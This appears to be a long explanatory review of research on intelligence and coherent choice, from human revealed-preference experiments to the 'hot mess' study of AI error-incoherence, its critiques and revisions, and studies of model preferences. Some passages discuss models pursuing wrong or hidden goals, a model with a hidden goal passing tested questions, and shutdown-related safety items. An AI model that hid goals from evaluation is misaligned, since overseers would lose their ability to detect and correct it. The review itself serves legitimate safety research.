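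The most general candidate is the way people think during hypomania. MacCabe and colleagues describe quick access to words and memories, with ideas following one another in unusual combinations. Any system that connects ideas more freely might find more combinations, both good and bad. Raising a language model's temperature has a roughly similar effect, but operators can do that without changing what the model has learned, so a more capable model needn't run at a higher temperature.

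## Intelligence and consistent choice in people and animals

Economists can directly test whether people's choices contradict each other. In these experiments, people who score higher on ability tests choose slightly more consistently, with correlations of around 0.2. But intelligence makes little difference to several well-known biases, including one that violates the axioms of expected utility theory.

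### How to find a contradiction

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a day on apples and pears. On Monday apples cost $1 each and pears $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

| Basket | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples and 4 pears (Monday's choice) | $10 | $8 |
| 4 apples and 2 pears (Tuesday's choice) | $8 | $10 |

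On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $2 left for more fruit. Buying Monday's basket instead therefore reveals a preference for it. On Tuesday the shopper reveals the opposite preference in the same way, so no utility function that values extra fruit can describe both choices. The choices would be consistent if the shopper had bought 4 apples and 3 pears on Monday and 3 apples and 4 pears on Tuesday, because each basket would have cost $11 on the day the shopper bought the other.

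The full test, called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, also detects cycles among three or more baskets. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of choices passes this test, some utility function can describe them all.

Many people contradict themselves at least slightly, so researchers use an efficiency index to measure how serious the contradictions are. The index is the largest fraction we can multiply every budget by without leaving any contradictions. If we shrink the shopper's budget from $10 to $8, the rejected basket costs the whole budget each day, and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, meaning roughly that the shopper wastes up to 20% of the money by choosing inconsistently. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

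Shah objected that any behaviour fits some utility function. That objection doesn't apply here, because the experimenter decides in advance that only the contents of the baskets count. But someone who simply wanted pears on Monday and apples on Tuesday would then fail the test too.

### Consistency, education and wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this test online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts. The accounts had different prices, like the apples and pears, and the prices changed each round. At the end, the computer picked one round and one account at random, and the person received €0.25 for each point in that account in that round.

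The average efficiency index was 0.881. People with less education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than those with more, people with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those with high incomes, and old people scored 5.1 points lower than young people. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954 on a harder version of the task with 50 choices.

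Education is only a rough guide to intelligence, but 467 of the Dutch participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the participant has to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but the tempting one is 10. Test scores had a correlation of 0.193 with the efficiency index, so each accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. The test partly measures whether people stop to check an answer, so it isn't a pure measure of ability either.

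Choi and colleagues also found that consistency was linked to wealth. Among households with similar incomes, education and occupations, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 15–19% more wealth. Controlling for reflection scores weakened this link but didn't remove it, so consistent choice seems to involve something the reflection test doesn't measure.

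A high score didn't always mean good choices. Twenty-nine people almost always put all their points in the same account, even when it was the more expensive one. Doing this every time is perfectly consistent, but it wastes points because both accounts were equally likely to pay out. When the researchers also scored people on whether they treated the two accounts alike, the average index fell to 0.733.

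### Truck drivers and school students

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, gave 1,066 trainees at an American trucking company a standard IQ test made up of visual pattern puzzles. The trainees then chose between a lottery, such as an even chance of $10 or $2, and a fixed payment that rose over six choices. Someone who takes $5 instead of the lottery should not go back to the lottery when the fixed payment is $6. The trainees also made a similar set of choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later.

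Trainees in the top quarter for IQ were about 25% more likely than those in the bottom quarter to make consistent choices about lotteries, and about 15% more likely to make consistent choices about payments over time. Consistency correlated with IQ at 0.22 for lotteries and 0.21 for payments. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, schooling, income and personality.

*Who is "Behavioral"?* (Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro, 2012) studied 173 final-year students at a school in Chile over two years. Most had been at the school since kindergarten, so differences in schooling are less likely to explain the results. The students chose between 250 pesos (about 40 or 50 US cents) and an even chance of a larger sum, and between 500 pesos now and another amount in a week. The researchers counted how often each student's choices matched those of a perfectly patient person who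 cared only about the average payout.

In the first year, 11% of students did this for every lottery and 28% for every choice about waiting. Students who scored one standard deviation higher in maths were about 6 percentage points more likely to do so for lotteries and 9 points more likely for choices about waiting. In the second year, the link with maths scores was just as clear for choices about waiting, but for lotteries it was weaker and could have been due to chance.

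A student who always takes the certain 250 pesos doesn't break any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The researchers count this caution as a mistake because of an argument by the economist Matthew Rabin. If people judge gambles by their effect on total wealth, then someone who would always refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. Almost nobody would refuse the second gamble if the prize were large enough, so great caution over small sums conflicts with how people treat large ones. The Chilean experiment didn't offer large sums, so it shows how far students were from a standard of good choice, not whether they contradicted themselves.

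Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the results. In the second year, only 5 of the 81 students made any mistake when asked to compare the average payouts. In a later experiment with 20 younger students, writing down reasons for their decisions raised the average number of patient choices from 4.25 to 5.05 out of six. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people often don't use their ability to choose better. Benjamin and colleagues also tested Harvard undergraduates. Only 36% of those with a perfect score on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, chose the better average payout every time.

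### Fewer mistakes or different preferences

Burks and colleagues thought that intelligence also changes what people want, because more intelligent trainees took more of the risks that paid well on average. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) suspected that random mistakes could produce the same pattern.

Imagine two people with identical attitudes to risk who go through a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Given those attitudes, both should choose the safer lottery twice. One of them always does so, but the other picks at random 40% of the time and chooses it 3.2 times on average, which makes them look more cautious. In general, someone who should choose the safer lottery n times, and picks at random with probability e, will choose it this often on average:

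n + (5 − n)e

Random choices pull the number of safer choices towards five. If a careful person and a careless person should both choose the safer lottery seven times on a list, the careless one would average 6.2 and look more willing to take risks.

Andersson and colleagues gave two different lists to a random sample of Danish adults, who had also solved up to 20 visual puzzles. On one list, people who scored higher on the puzzles made slightly fewer safe choices (a correlation of −0.073 among the 1,756 people analyzed). On the other, higher scorers made slightly more (0.114 among 1,142 people). If ability made people bolder, higher scorers should have made fewer safe choices on both lists. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that allowed some people to choose more randomly than others. In that model, ability predicted how random people's choices were but no longer clearly predicted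 their attitude to risk.

This affects how to read the other studies, because someone with coherent preferences who sometimes presses the wrong button can fail a revealed-preference test, just like someone whose preferences contain a cycle. If intelligence mainly reduces random mistakes, part of the correlation of 0.2 reflects run-to-run consistency, and the link with preference coherence is weaker than it looks. Researchers could separate random mistakes from incoherent preferences by giving people the same choices several times and checking whether the same contradictions came back.

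A similar link appears in much simpler tasks, such as pressing the button next to whichever light comes on. A 2016 meta-analysis by Philipp Doebler and Barbara Scheffler found that more intelligent people's reaction times vary less from trial to trial, though the relationship is modest. They also react faster on average, and faster times usually vary less. Someone who averages 300 milliseconds with a spread of 30 is no steadier, relative to their average, than someone who averages 400 with a spread of 40.

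The distinction between mistakes and preferences may be less sharp than this suggests. *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics* (Enke, 2024), a review of recent research, describes the idea that many apparently separate oddities in people's choices come from a few ways of simplifying hard problems, including rough approximation. On this account, people can make systematic mistakes because they are approximating, and more ability would help only if they used it to approximate less.

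### Biases that intelligence barely affects

Psychologists have found weaker links between intelligence and consistent choice. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many classic biases, including the framing effect, were unrelated to cognitive ability. In the standard example of framing, a disease threatens 600 people, and most people prefer a programme that will save 200 of them for certain to a gamble with the same average result. If the sure option is described instead as 400 people dying, most prefer the gamble, although the outcomes are the same. Certainty effects that violate the axioms of expected utility theory, as in the Allais paradox, were also unrelated to ability, so the findings bear directly on preference coherence.

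Ability did help with some problems. In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that more able people were less prone to belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. They were also less prone to probability matching, which means guessing each outcome as often as it occurs. If a light is red 70% of the time, the best strategy is to guess red every time, which is right on 70% of guesses. Guessing red only 70% of the time is right on 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

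Experimental design may explain some of the difference. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, many of the classic biases are quite independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of the problem. One group reads about saving 200 people and another reads about 400 deaths, so no participant has a chance to notice that their answers to the two versions would conflict. Benjamin and colleagues cite earlier work by Stanovich and West in which people with greater cognitive skill did show less framing. Intelligence may help people repair a contradiction once they see it, without preventing it in the first place.

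Visibility can't be the whole explanation, because the Dutch participants had no easy way to see contradictions among 25 changing sets of prices, and those with better reflection scores were still more consistent. Noise is another possible explanation. The Dutch test counts one person's random mistakes as contradictions, while a comparison between two groups detects only mistakes that people tend to make in the same direction. Random answers also reduce the measured bias. Suppose 70% of careful people choose the certain option under one description and 30% under the other, a gap of 40 percentage points. If another group has the same bias but answers at random a fifth of the time, its figures will be 66% and 34%, a gap of 32 points. A noisier group can therefore look less biased than it is, which might cancel out a real advantage for more able people.

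The participants were also mostly university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, so any link with ability is harder to detect. Even so, some biases seem almost unrelated to intelligence. The clearest case is myside bias, the habit of judging evidence and arguments in a way that favours what one already believes. Stanovich (2013) reports that the size of this bias is very weakly related to intelligence across a wide range of experiments.

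If intelligence reduces random mistakes more than shared biases, more intelligent people's remaining mistakes should be more systematic. Their error-incoherence would then be lower, the opposite of what the hot mess theory predicts. This is only a guess, because none of these studies measured bias and variance on the same task.

### The bias blind spot

Most people think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that this blind spot was slightly larger in people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability and reflection. Their paper says twice that most biases are negatively correlated with ability and that the blind spot is an exception, as a LessWrong post, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out. A *New Yorker* article had taken the study to mean that clever people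 are more prone to biases in general.

The result still matters for Omohundro's argument about self-repair, because he assumes that a capable mind will look for its own irrationalities. In the 2012 study, the more able participants were not generally less biased on the tests, but they were more confident that biases affected other people more than them. People who think they have few contradictions have less reason to look for them. A machine that could inspect its own workings might not have this problem.

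### Children and monkeys

Sohl-Dickstein's raters thought that simpler creatures were more coherent. One way to test this with choices instead of opinions is to study young children. In *GARP for Kids* (2001), William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry asked seven-year-olds, eleven-year-olds and undergraduates to choose 11 times between bundles of crisps and cartons of juice. Only about a quarter of the seven-year-olds chose without contradicting themselves, compared with roughly 60% of the eleven-year-olds and slightly more of the undergraduates.

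The youngest and least capable group was the least consistent. But the undergraduates, who could solve much harder problems than the eleven-year-olds, were barely more consistent. Consistency may level off once a child can keep a few options in mind, at least for choices as simple as these. Older participants also tend to have better attention and more practice at choosing, so we can't attribute the whole difference to intelligence.

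Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to trade metal tokens for food. Their 2006 paper *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* reports that the monkeys bought more of a food when it became cheaper, much as the revealed-preference test requires. This suggests that a small-brained animal can have fairly coherent preferences in a simple market.

The monkeys also showed a bias found in people. One experimenter showed a monkey one piece of apple and half the time added a second. Another showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both handed over one and a half pieces on average, but the monkeys chose the first experimenter in about 71% of trials. They seemed to treat the missing piece as a loss. They didn't lose food on average by choosing this way, so it isn't a money pump, but it resembles the framing effect in people. If monkeys have the same bias,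 it probably doesn't come from the complexity of human thought.

Neither experiment supports a general rule that simpler minds are more coherent. The capuchin study involved only a handful of animals and a few kinds of food, so we can't conclude from it whether monkeys are more or less consistent than people. For a fair comparison, both species would have to make the same number of choices, with similar changes in price, between things that mattered equally to both species.

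### Aims over a lifetime

The efficiency index covers a short series of choices about money, while the self-sabotage that Sohl-Dickstein sees in people mostly involves plans that take months or years. A person could therefore divide points between two accounts with perfect consistency and still repeatedly abandon careers.

Burks and colleagues came closest to measuring this. The company cancelled the trainee drivers' training debt only if they stayed for a year, and more than half left before then. Trainees in the top quarter for IQ were about twice as likely as those in the bottom quarter to stay for at least six months. The trainees also played a game that tested planning, in which players took turns adding one, two or three points and tried to be the one to reach 15. How well they played predicted who would stay, even when the researchers controlled for IQ.

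This looks like goal persistence, but staying for six months was only weakly correlated with how consistently trainees chose, at 0.07 for choices about lotteries and 0.10 for choices about payments over time. Leaving could also be the right decision, since a driver who wanted to support a family might serve that aim by moving to a better job.

The Dutch results on wealth cover a longer period, because a household's savings reflect many decisions over many years. They suggest that people who choose consistently in an experiment also manage money better outside it. But a household can grow rich while its members keep changing their minds about what the money is for. To find out whether intelligent people pursue steadier aims, researchers would have to ask people what they wanted and follow them for decades, recording which aims they kept, which they changed for good reasons and which they undermined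 by their own actions.

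## Do capable models fail the same way each time?

None of the studies of people separated systematic mistakes from random ones on the same task. This is easier with an AI model, because researchers can give it the same question 30 times and it won't remember the earlier attempts. Hägele and colleagues did this with models from 2025 and found that random variation made up a larger share of a model's error on problems that took it longer to reason through. Model size had no consistent effect. Critics objected to the measure, and a later analysis of the same data found that larger models were more consistent by several other measures, even on the hardest questions.

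### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0, and two models each answer it four times.

| Answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Error here is the average squared distance from the right answer, and error-incoherence is the share of that error that comes from variance. As with the earlier fare estimates, the more accurate model has the higher error-incoherence score.

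To score a model on a whole set of questions, the researchers add up the variance and the error over all of them:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Questions with large errors therefore count for more than questions the model nearly always gets right. Statisticians usually apply this split to a training method by training several models and comparing them. Hägele's team instead kept the trained model fixed and varied the random sampling of its answers and, on some tests, the examples in its prompt.

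Many of the questions were multiple choice, so there was no numerical distance to square. The main measure instead treats each answer as a set of probabilities, with f(c) the probability the model gives option c. The error on each attempt is −log f(correct option), which is 0 when the model gives the correct option a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

The split also needs the model's typical answer, f̄. This is the geometric mean of its answers, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

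f̄(c) ∝ exp(average of log f(c))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, q, departs from another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log(p(c) / q(c))

If y gives the correct option a probability of 1, then:

average error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

D(y ‖ f̄) replaces squared bias, and the average of D(f̄ ‖ f) is the variance. Suppose a model chooses between two options and gives the right one a probability of 80% on one attempt and 20% on the next. Its typical answer is 50%. Its average error is 0.916, with 0.693 from bias and 0.223 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.24. The researchers found similar trends with the Brier score, which squares the differences between probabilities.

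### The models and the tests

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of them can reason before answering.

| Test | What the model does | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers difficult science questions | Low probability on the correct option |
| MMLU | Answers general knowledge questions (5,700 in this experiment) | Low probability on the correct option |
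| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes 500 reported problems in real software | Failed software tests |
| Model-written evaluations | Says what it would do in situations such as being switched off | Departure from the answer labelled as safe |

Suppose a SWE-bench task has two software tests. If a model always passes one and passes the other in half of its runs, its error is 0.25, and half of that error is variance.

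In most experiments, the researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three answers with each set. When they checked this with 100 answers per question, the overall estimates stabilized after about 30. Estimates for single questions were less stable, because extra attempts kept producing rare answers.

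The researchers also asked the Anthropic and OpenAI models to give a probability for each option. An uncertain model could then spread its probability across several options on every attempt instead of picking a different letter each time.

### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups, and calculated error-incoherence for each. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups where the model had reasoned longer. On SWE-bench, it also rose with the number of actions a model took, most steeply for o3-mini, which started from the lowest level.

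The safety questions gave noisier results. For the multiple-choice versions, the researchers left out sets of questions with no noticeable trend, so the published charts make the pattern look more uniform than it was. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected, but the researchers had picked this question because it was among the most variable.

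They also removed the answer options from some safety questions, converted the models' written answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how widely these spread. The spread generally grew with longer reasoning. It measures only variance, since these questions had no correct answer from which to calculate bias.

Models reason longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong. A hard question with a tempting wrong answer can produce the same mistake every time, so it wasn't inevitable that more of the error would come from variance, although one participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the difficulty of the questions made this trivially obvious.

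To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty, the researchers split each question's answers at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning.

For example, suppose a model gives 15 short answers and 15 long ones to a question with four options, and nine in each group are right. The six wrong short answers are all B, while the six wrong long ones are split evenly among B, C and D. Error-incoherence by the squared-error measure is 0.60 for the short answers and 0.73 for the long ones.

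This comparison still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes errors more variable. A short argument may lead naturally to only one wrong option, while either of the others may take a longer argument to reach. The pattern would then come from the question, regardless of which model answered it.

Deliberately changing the amount of reasoning is a better test of cause. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If reasoning itself made errors more variable, error-incoherence should have risen. Long reasoning at a given budget is therefore probably more a sign that a model is struggling than the reason its errors vary.

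Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets let models go back and correct mistakes. To look for such corrections, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning. On GPQA, they found no clear link between how often it did so and error-incoherence. On MMLU, error-incoherence was *higher* for questions on which a model wrote "Wait" more often relative to the length of its reasoning, and the pattern was similar across model sizes.

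A March 2026 LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes instead that models make errors on long tasks because they lose track of instructions they read much earlier. Researchers could test this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the model decides. If the error disappears, the model had probably lost track of the instruction. The post also distinguishes failing to look for missing information from having the wrong values, but reports no experiment.

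### Larger models on easy and hard questions

The researchers compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models did better in every group. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions and rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the rise noisy.

Error-incoherence can rise while both parts of the error shrink. Suppose a small model's error on hard questions consists of 8 units of squared bias and 2 of variance, and a larger model's consists of 2 and 1. The larger model's variance is half as large, but its error-incoherence is 0.33 instead of 0.20. This seems to have happened with Qwen3. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group of questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hardest ones.

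The researchers repeated the experiment on GPQA and with two other model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did. On GPQA questions that took equally long to reason through, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence, although the larger ones were more accurate.

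### Networks that imitate an optimiser

The researchers also trained small networks to copy a program that finds the lowest point of a smooth valley. The valley was a four-dimensional version of this function:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The lowest point is at x = b, and the matrix A determines the valley's shape. In this experiment the valley curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes it hard to descend efficiently. The program always moved a fixed distance down the steepest slope. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 of the program's paths to predict the next step from the current position.

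Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

However, variance here means variation across starting points, not random samples, because the researchers set the temperature to zero. A network could take the same path every time from a given starting point and still get a high score if paths from different points ended on different sides of the bottom.

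The networks were also copying individual steps from a program that always had the right goal, so the experiment shows how copying errors build up when a network depends on its own earlier steps, not how a system might acquire a wrong goal.

### Averaging many answers

Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. If one answer has 1 unit of squared bias and 3 of variance, its error-incoherence is 0.75. The average of four independent answers has 0.75 units of variance, which lowers error-incoherence to 0.43. Averaging 32 answers would lower it to about 0.09.

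The researchers confirmed this with o4-mini on GPQA, using 320 answers to each question and averaging up to 32 at a time. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as expected from the arithmetic. Averaging is less useful when the model acts in the world. An assistant can compare several draft itineraries before booking a flight, but it can't average actions such as the booking itself.

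### The February 2026 critique

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM first objects to the word "incoherence" because it suggests confused or self-undermining behaviour. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would score almost exactly 1 for incoherence, even though its errors would be tiny. RobertM sees no reason to conclude that such a model couldn't pursue a goal contrary to human interests. A broken model that always gives the same output could score 0.

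A participant in the discussion compared the paper to a mistake described in the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. The mistake is to name something in software after a familiar human trait, study the software, and then announce discoveries about the trait. This criticism seems right about the paper's original wording. The experiments measured the share of error that comes from variance, but the title and introduction invited readers to think of a "hot mess".

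RobertM also thought the abstract was misleading about the results on model size. It emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. With Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. RobertM thought the rises with Qwen3 looked like noise. RobertM at first overstated the case by saying that coherence rose with size in almost every experiment, but corrected this after another participant pointed out that some comparisons between models showed no clear pattern.

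The most important objection is to the paper's comparison of bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. A model can also fail consistently because it lacks an ability. A beginner who loses every chess game by overlooking the same threat isn't trying to lose. In the optimiser experiment, the smaller networks had higher bias because they got stuck before they reached the bottom, and nothing suggests that they were aiming for another point.

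A later study, *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026), supports this objection. When two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, attempted the same problem several times, each tended to first go wrong at a similar stage, usually when turning the problem into mathematics or carrying out the solution. The study attributes this to missing abilities. If larger models gain those abilities, their bias will fall whether or not their goals have improved.

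### The authors' replies and revisions

One of the paper's authors agreed in the LessWrong discussion that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author distinguished this from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one attempt fit together. The author also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety.

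Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper, but defended the research. He accepted that the relationship between error-incoherence and model size was complicated, but called the one with task length very robust. He also thought that a model with high variance and very low bias would be reassuring, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and change over time. But error-incoherence describes mistakes on the questions tested, and a model with a hidden goal might answer all of those correctly.

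He found the distinction between ability and goals confusing because, as he correctly noted, a lack of ability can itself make a model tend to behave in a certain way. This shows why the two sides disagreed. The measure records what a model does consistently, regardless of the cause, but an argument about an AI system pursuing a wrong goal depends on why the system behaves as it does.

The team then revised both texts. The abstract on the conference's website still says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act, but the revised paper says that their "failures" become more incoherent. Much of the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

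In the blog post, Hägele and colleagues replaced the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". They added that the method needs well-defined right answers, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. They kept the prediction that future failures may resemble industrial accidents, but now call their results "a piece of evidence" for it.

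The corrections clarify what the team measured. They don't fully resolve the complaint about how the team presented the results on size, because the revised abstract still emphasises the settings in which larger models were more incoherent.

### Other measures of the same answers

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) later re-analysed the published data and found that when a model answers with a single letter, the KL measure counts all of its error as variance if its most common answer is right. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores 0.125.

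For a whole set of questions, they show that error-incoherence is roughly a ratio of two counts:

error-incoherence ≈ answers that differ from the model's most common answer / wrong answers

This ratio can rise when a model becomes more consistent. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong, with the same answer | 50 | 10 |
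| Other questions | 50, right 7 times in 10 | 90, right 9 times in 10 |
| Accuracy | 35% | 81% |
| Answers that differ from its most common one | 150 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 650 | 190 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The large model changes its answer less often and is right more than twice as often, but its error-incoherence is about twice as high.

This happens with the squared-error measure as well as the KL measure. Suppose a model chooses between two options and picks the right one with probability p. Its variance is then 2p(1 − p) and its error is 2(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is p. If all questions were equally hard, a model's error-incoherence would equal its accuracy.

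The score may have fallen on easy questions because real questions vary in difficulty. Once a large model stops making careless mistakes, most of its remaining errors may come from a few questions it always gets wrong. The answer key could be wrong for some of these, although Hägele and colleagues assumed it had no errors.

Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. They calculated how widely each model's answers spread over the options, how often two answers to the same question disagreed, how often an answer differed from the model's most common one, and how often a model got a question wrong that it usually got right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The same happened on GPQA.

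These results rule out the natural reading of the paper's headline, that the larger models in these families gave more erratic answers. They don't show that the original calculation was wrong, since a model that is usually right and occasionally wrong does have little systematic error. Run-to-run consistency and error-incoherence are different properties, and on the hardest questions both can increase with model size.

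### Evidence from newer models

Researchers have tested newer models repeatedly on the same tasks, though not with the same measure.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) comes closest to the original method. At each point in a text, it compares a smaller Qwen3 model's next-token probabilities with those of Qwen3-32B, then splits the squared gap into a bias-like part and a variance-like part. Both parts shrank between the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the 14-billion-parameter one, but the variance-like share rose from 31% to 49%.

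This is some independent evidence that bias falls faster than variance as models grow. But the comparison treats a larger model's probabilities as the truth, and it measures variance across possible tokens at one point in a text, not across repeated attempts.

Chakrabarti also found that false claims became more common as a response went on, especially in larger models. On one test, 63% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were false at the start of a response, compared with 11% of the largest model's. By the end, the smallest model's rate had risen by about 14% in relative terms and the largest model's by 153%. Those increases would bring the rates to about 72% and 28%, so the largest model would still be more accurate at the end.

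His plausible explanation for this is that once a model has randomly chosen a false statement, it builds on it. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. One random choice can therefore lead to a series of errors that fit together within one response but differ from those in the next.

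AI agents still often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analysed 22 models that each tried 108 tasks three times. Results were mixed for 515 of the 2,376 model-task pairs, or about 22%. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, the figure was 31% for 12 models. In *FIRE* (2026), each level of model passed 16 to 19 of 87 computing tasks on exactly one of two identical attempts.

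These figures don't show what share of the failures is random, but results for two models in *AeroCopilotBench* allow a rough estimate. Qwen3.7-max and Gemini 3.5 Flash each succeeded in about 59% of runs, but Qwen passed 37 of the 73 tasks all three times, while Gemini passed 31. This means at least 60% of Qwen's failures were on tasks it failed every time, while for Gemini that share could be as low as 17%. So two models with the same success rate can differ in how consistently they fail. A model that fails a task every time may still fail it in different ways. For most of the models, more than half of the steps missed in a failed run were steps the same model had completed in another run.

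*Memphis* (2026) describes much more systematic failures on a long task. A recent model called Sol repeatedly attempted a simulated job that involved finding lights and suitable stands. In all three rounds of testing, it was late with the wiring in one version of the job, stopped looking for lights in another, and improvised stands in a third. In an earlier simulator with different code, 14 of its 16 examined attempts failed because of improvised stands. This is a single case study, but it shows that a recent model can keep making the same mistakes on a long task. The mistakes look like poor judgement, and nothing suggests that Sol was pursuing a different goal.

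### Which findings survive

The link between long reasoning and variable errors is the strongest of the original findings. It appeared in several models and on tasks as different as science questions and programming. But there is little evidence that longer reasoning causes the variation, since giving models more room to reason usually reduced error-incoherence slightly. *Memphis* is also evidence against the link holding for every long task.

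The evidence doesn't show that larger models generally fail less coherently. Error-incoherence rose with model size on some hard questions and fell on many easier ones, while answers became more consistent from run to run even on the hard ones. This fits the view that capability alone doesn't determine how coherent a model is. On that view, more capable models should give more consistent answers to questions with one right answer, but their error-incoherence could rise or fall.

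## Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

A choice between receiving a kayak or a horse has no right answer, so researchers can't split a model's error into bias and variance. They can only check whether its choices are consistent with each other. The best-known study of this kind found that more capable models contradict themselves less and come closer to maximising a utility function. Later studies found that models' preferences often become inconsistent when researchers vary the options slightly or ask for exact values. Promising a model an outcome it prefers also doesn't improve its work.

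### Choices among 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Because models often favour one letter whatever it stands for, the researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times in each order. The list allows 124,750 pairs, so a program picked which to ask about, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value.

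A language model may choose the horse on one attempt and the kayak on the next, so no ordinary utility function can describe its choices exactly. The researchers therefore used a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the language model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility on that attempt. The probability that it chooses x over y is:

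P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the horse has a mean utility of 1.2 and a variance of 0.64, and the kayak has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.36. The difference between the means is 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the language model should choose the horse with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79%.

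The researchers fitted these means and variances to each model's choices, then compared the results with its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of sets, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately for more capable models.

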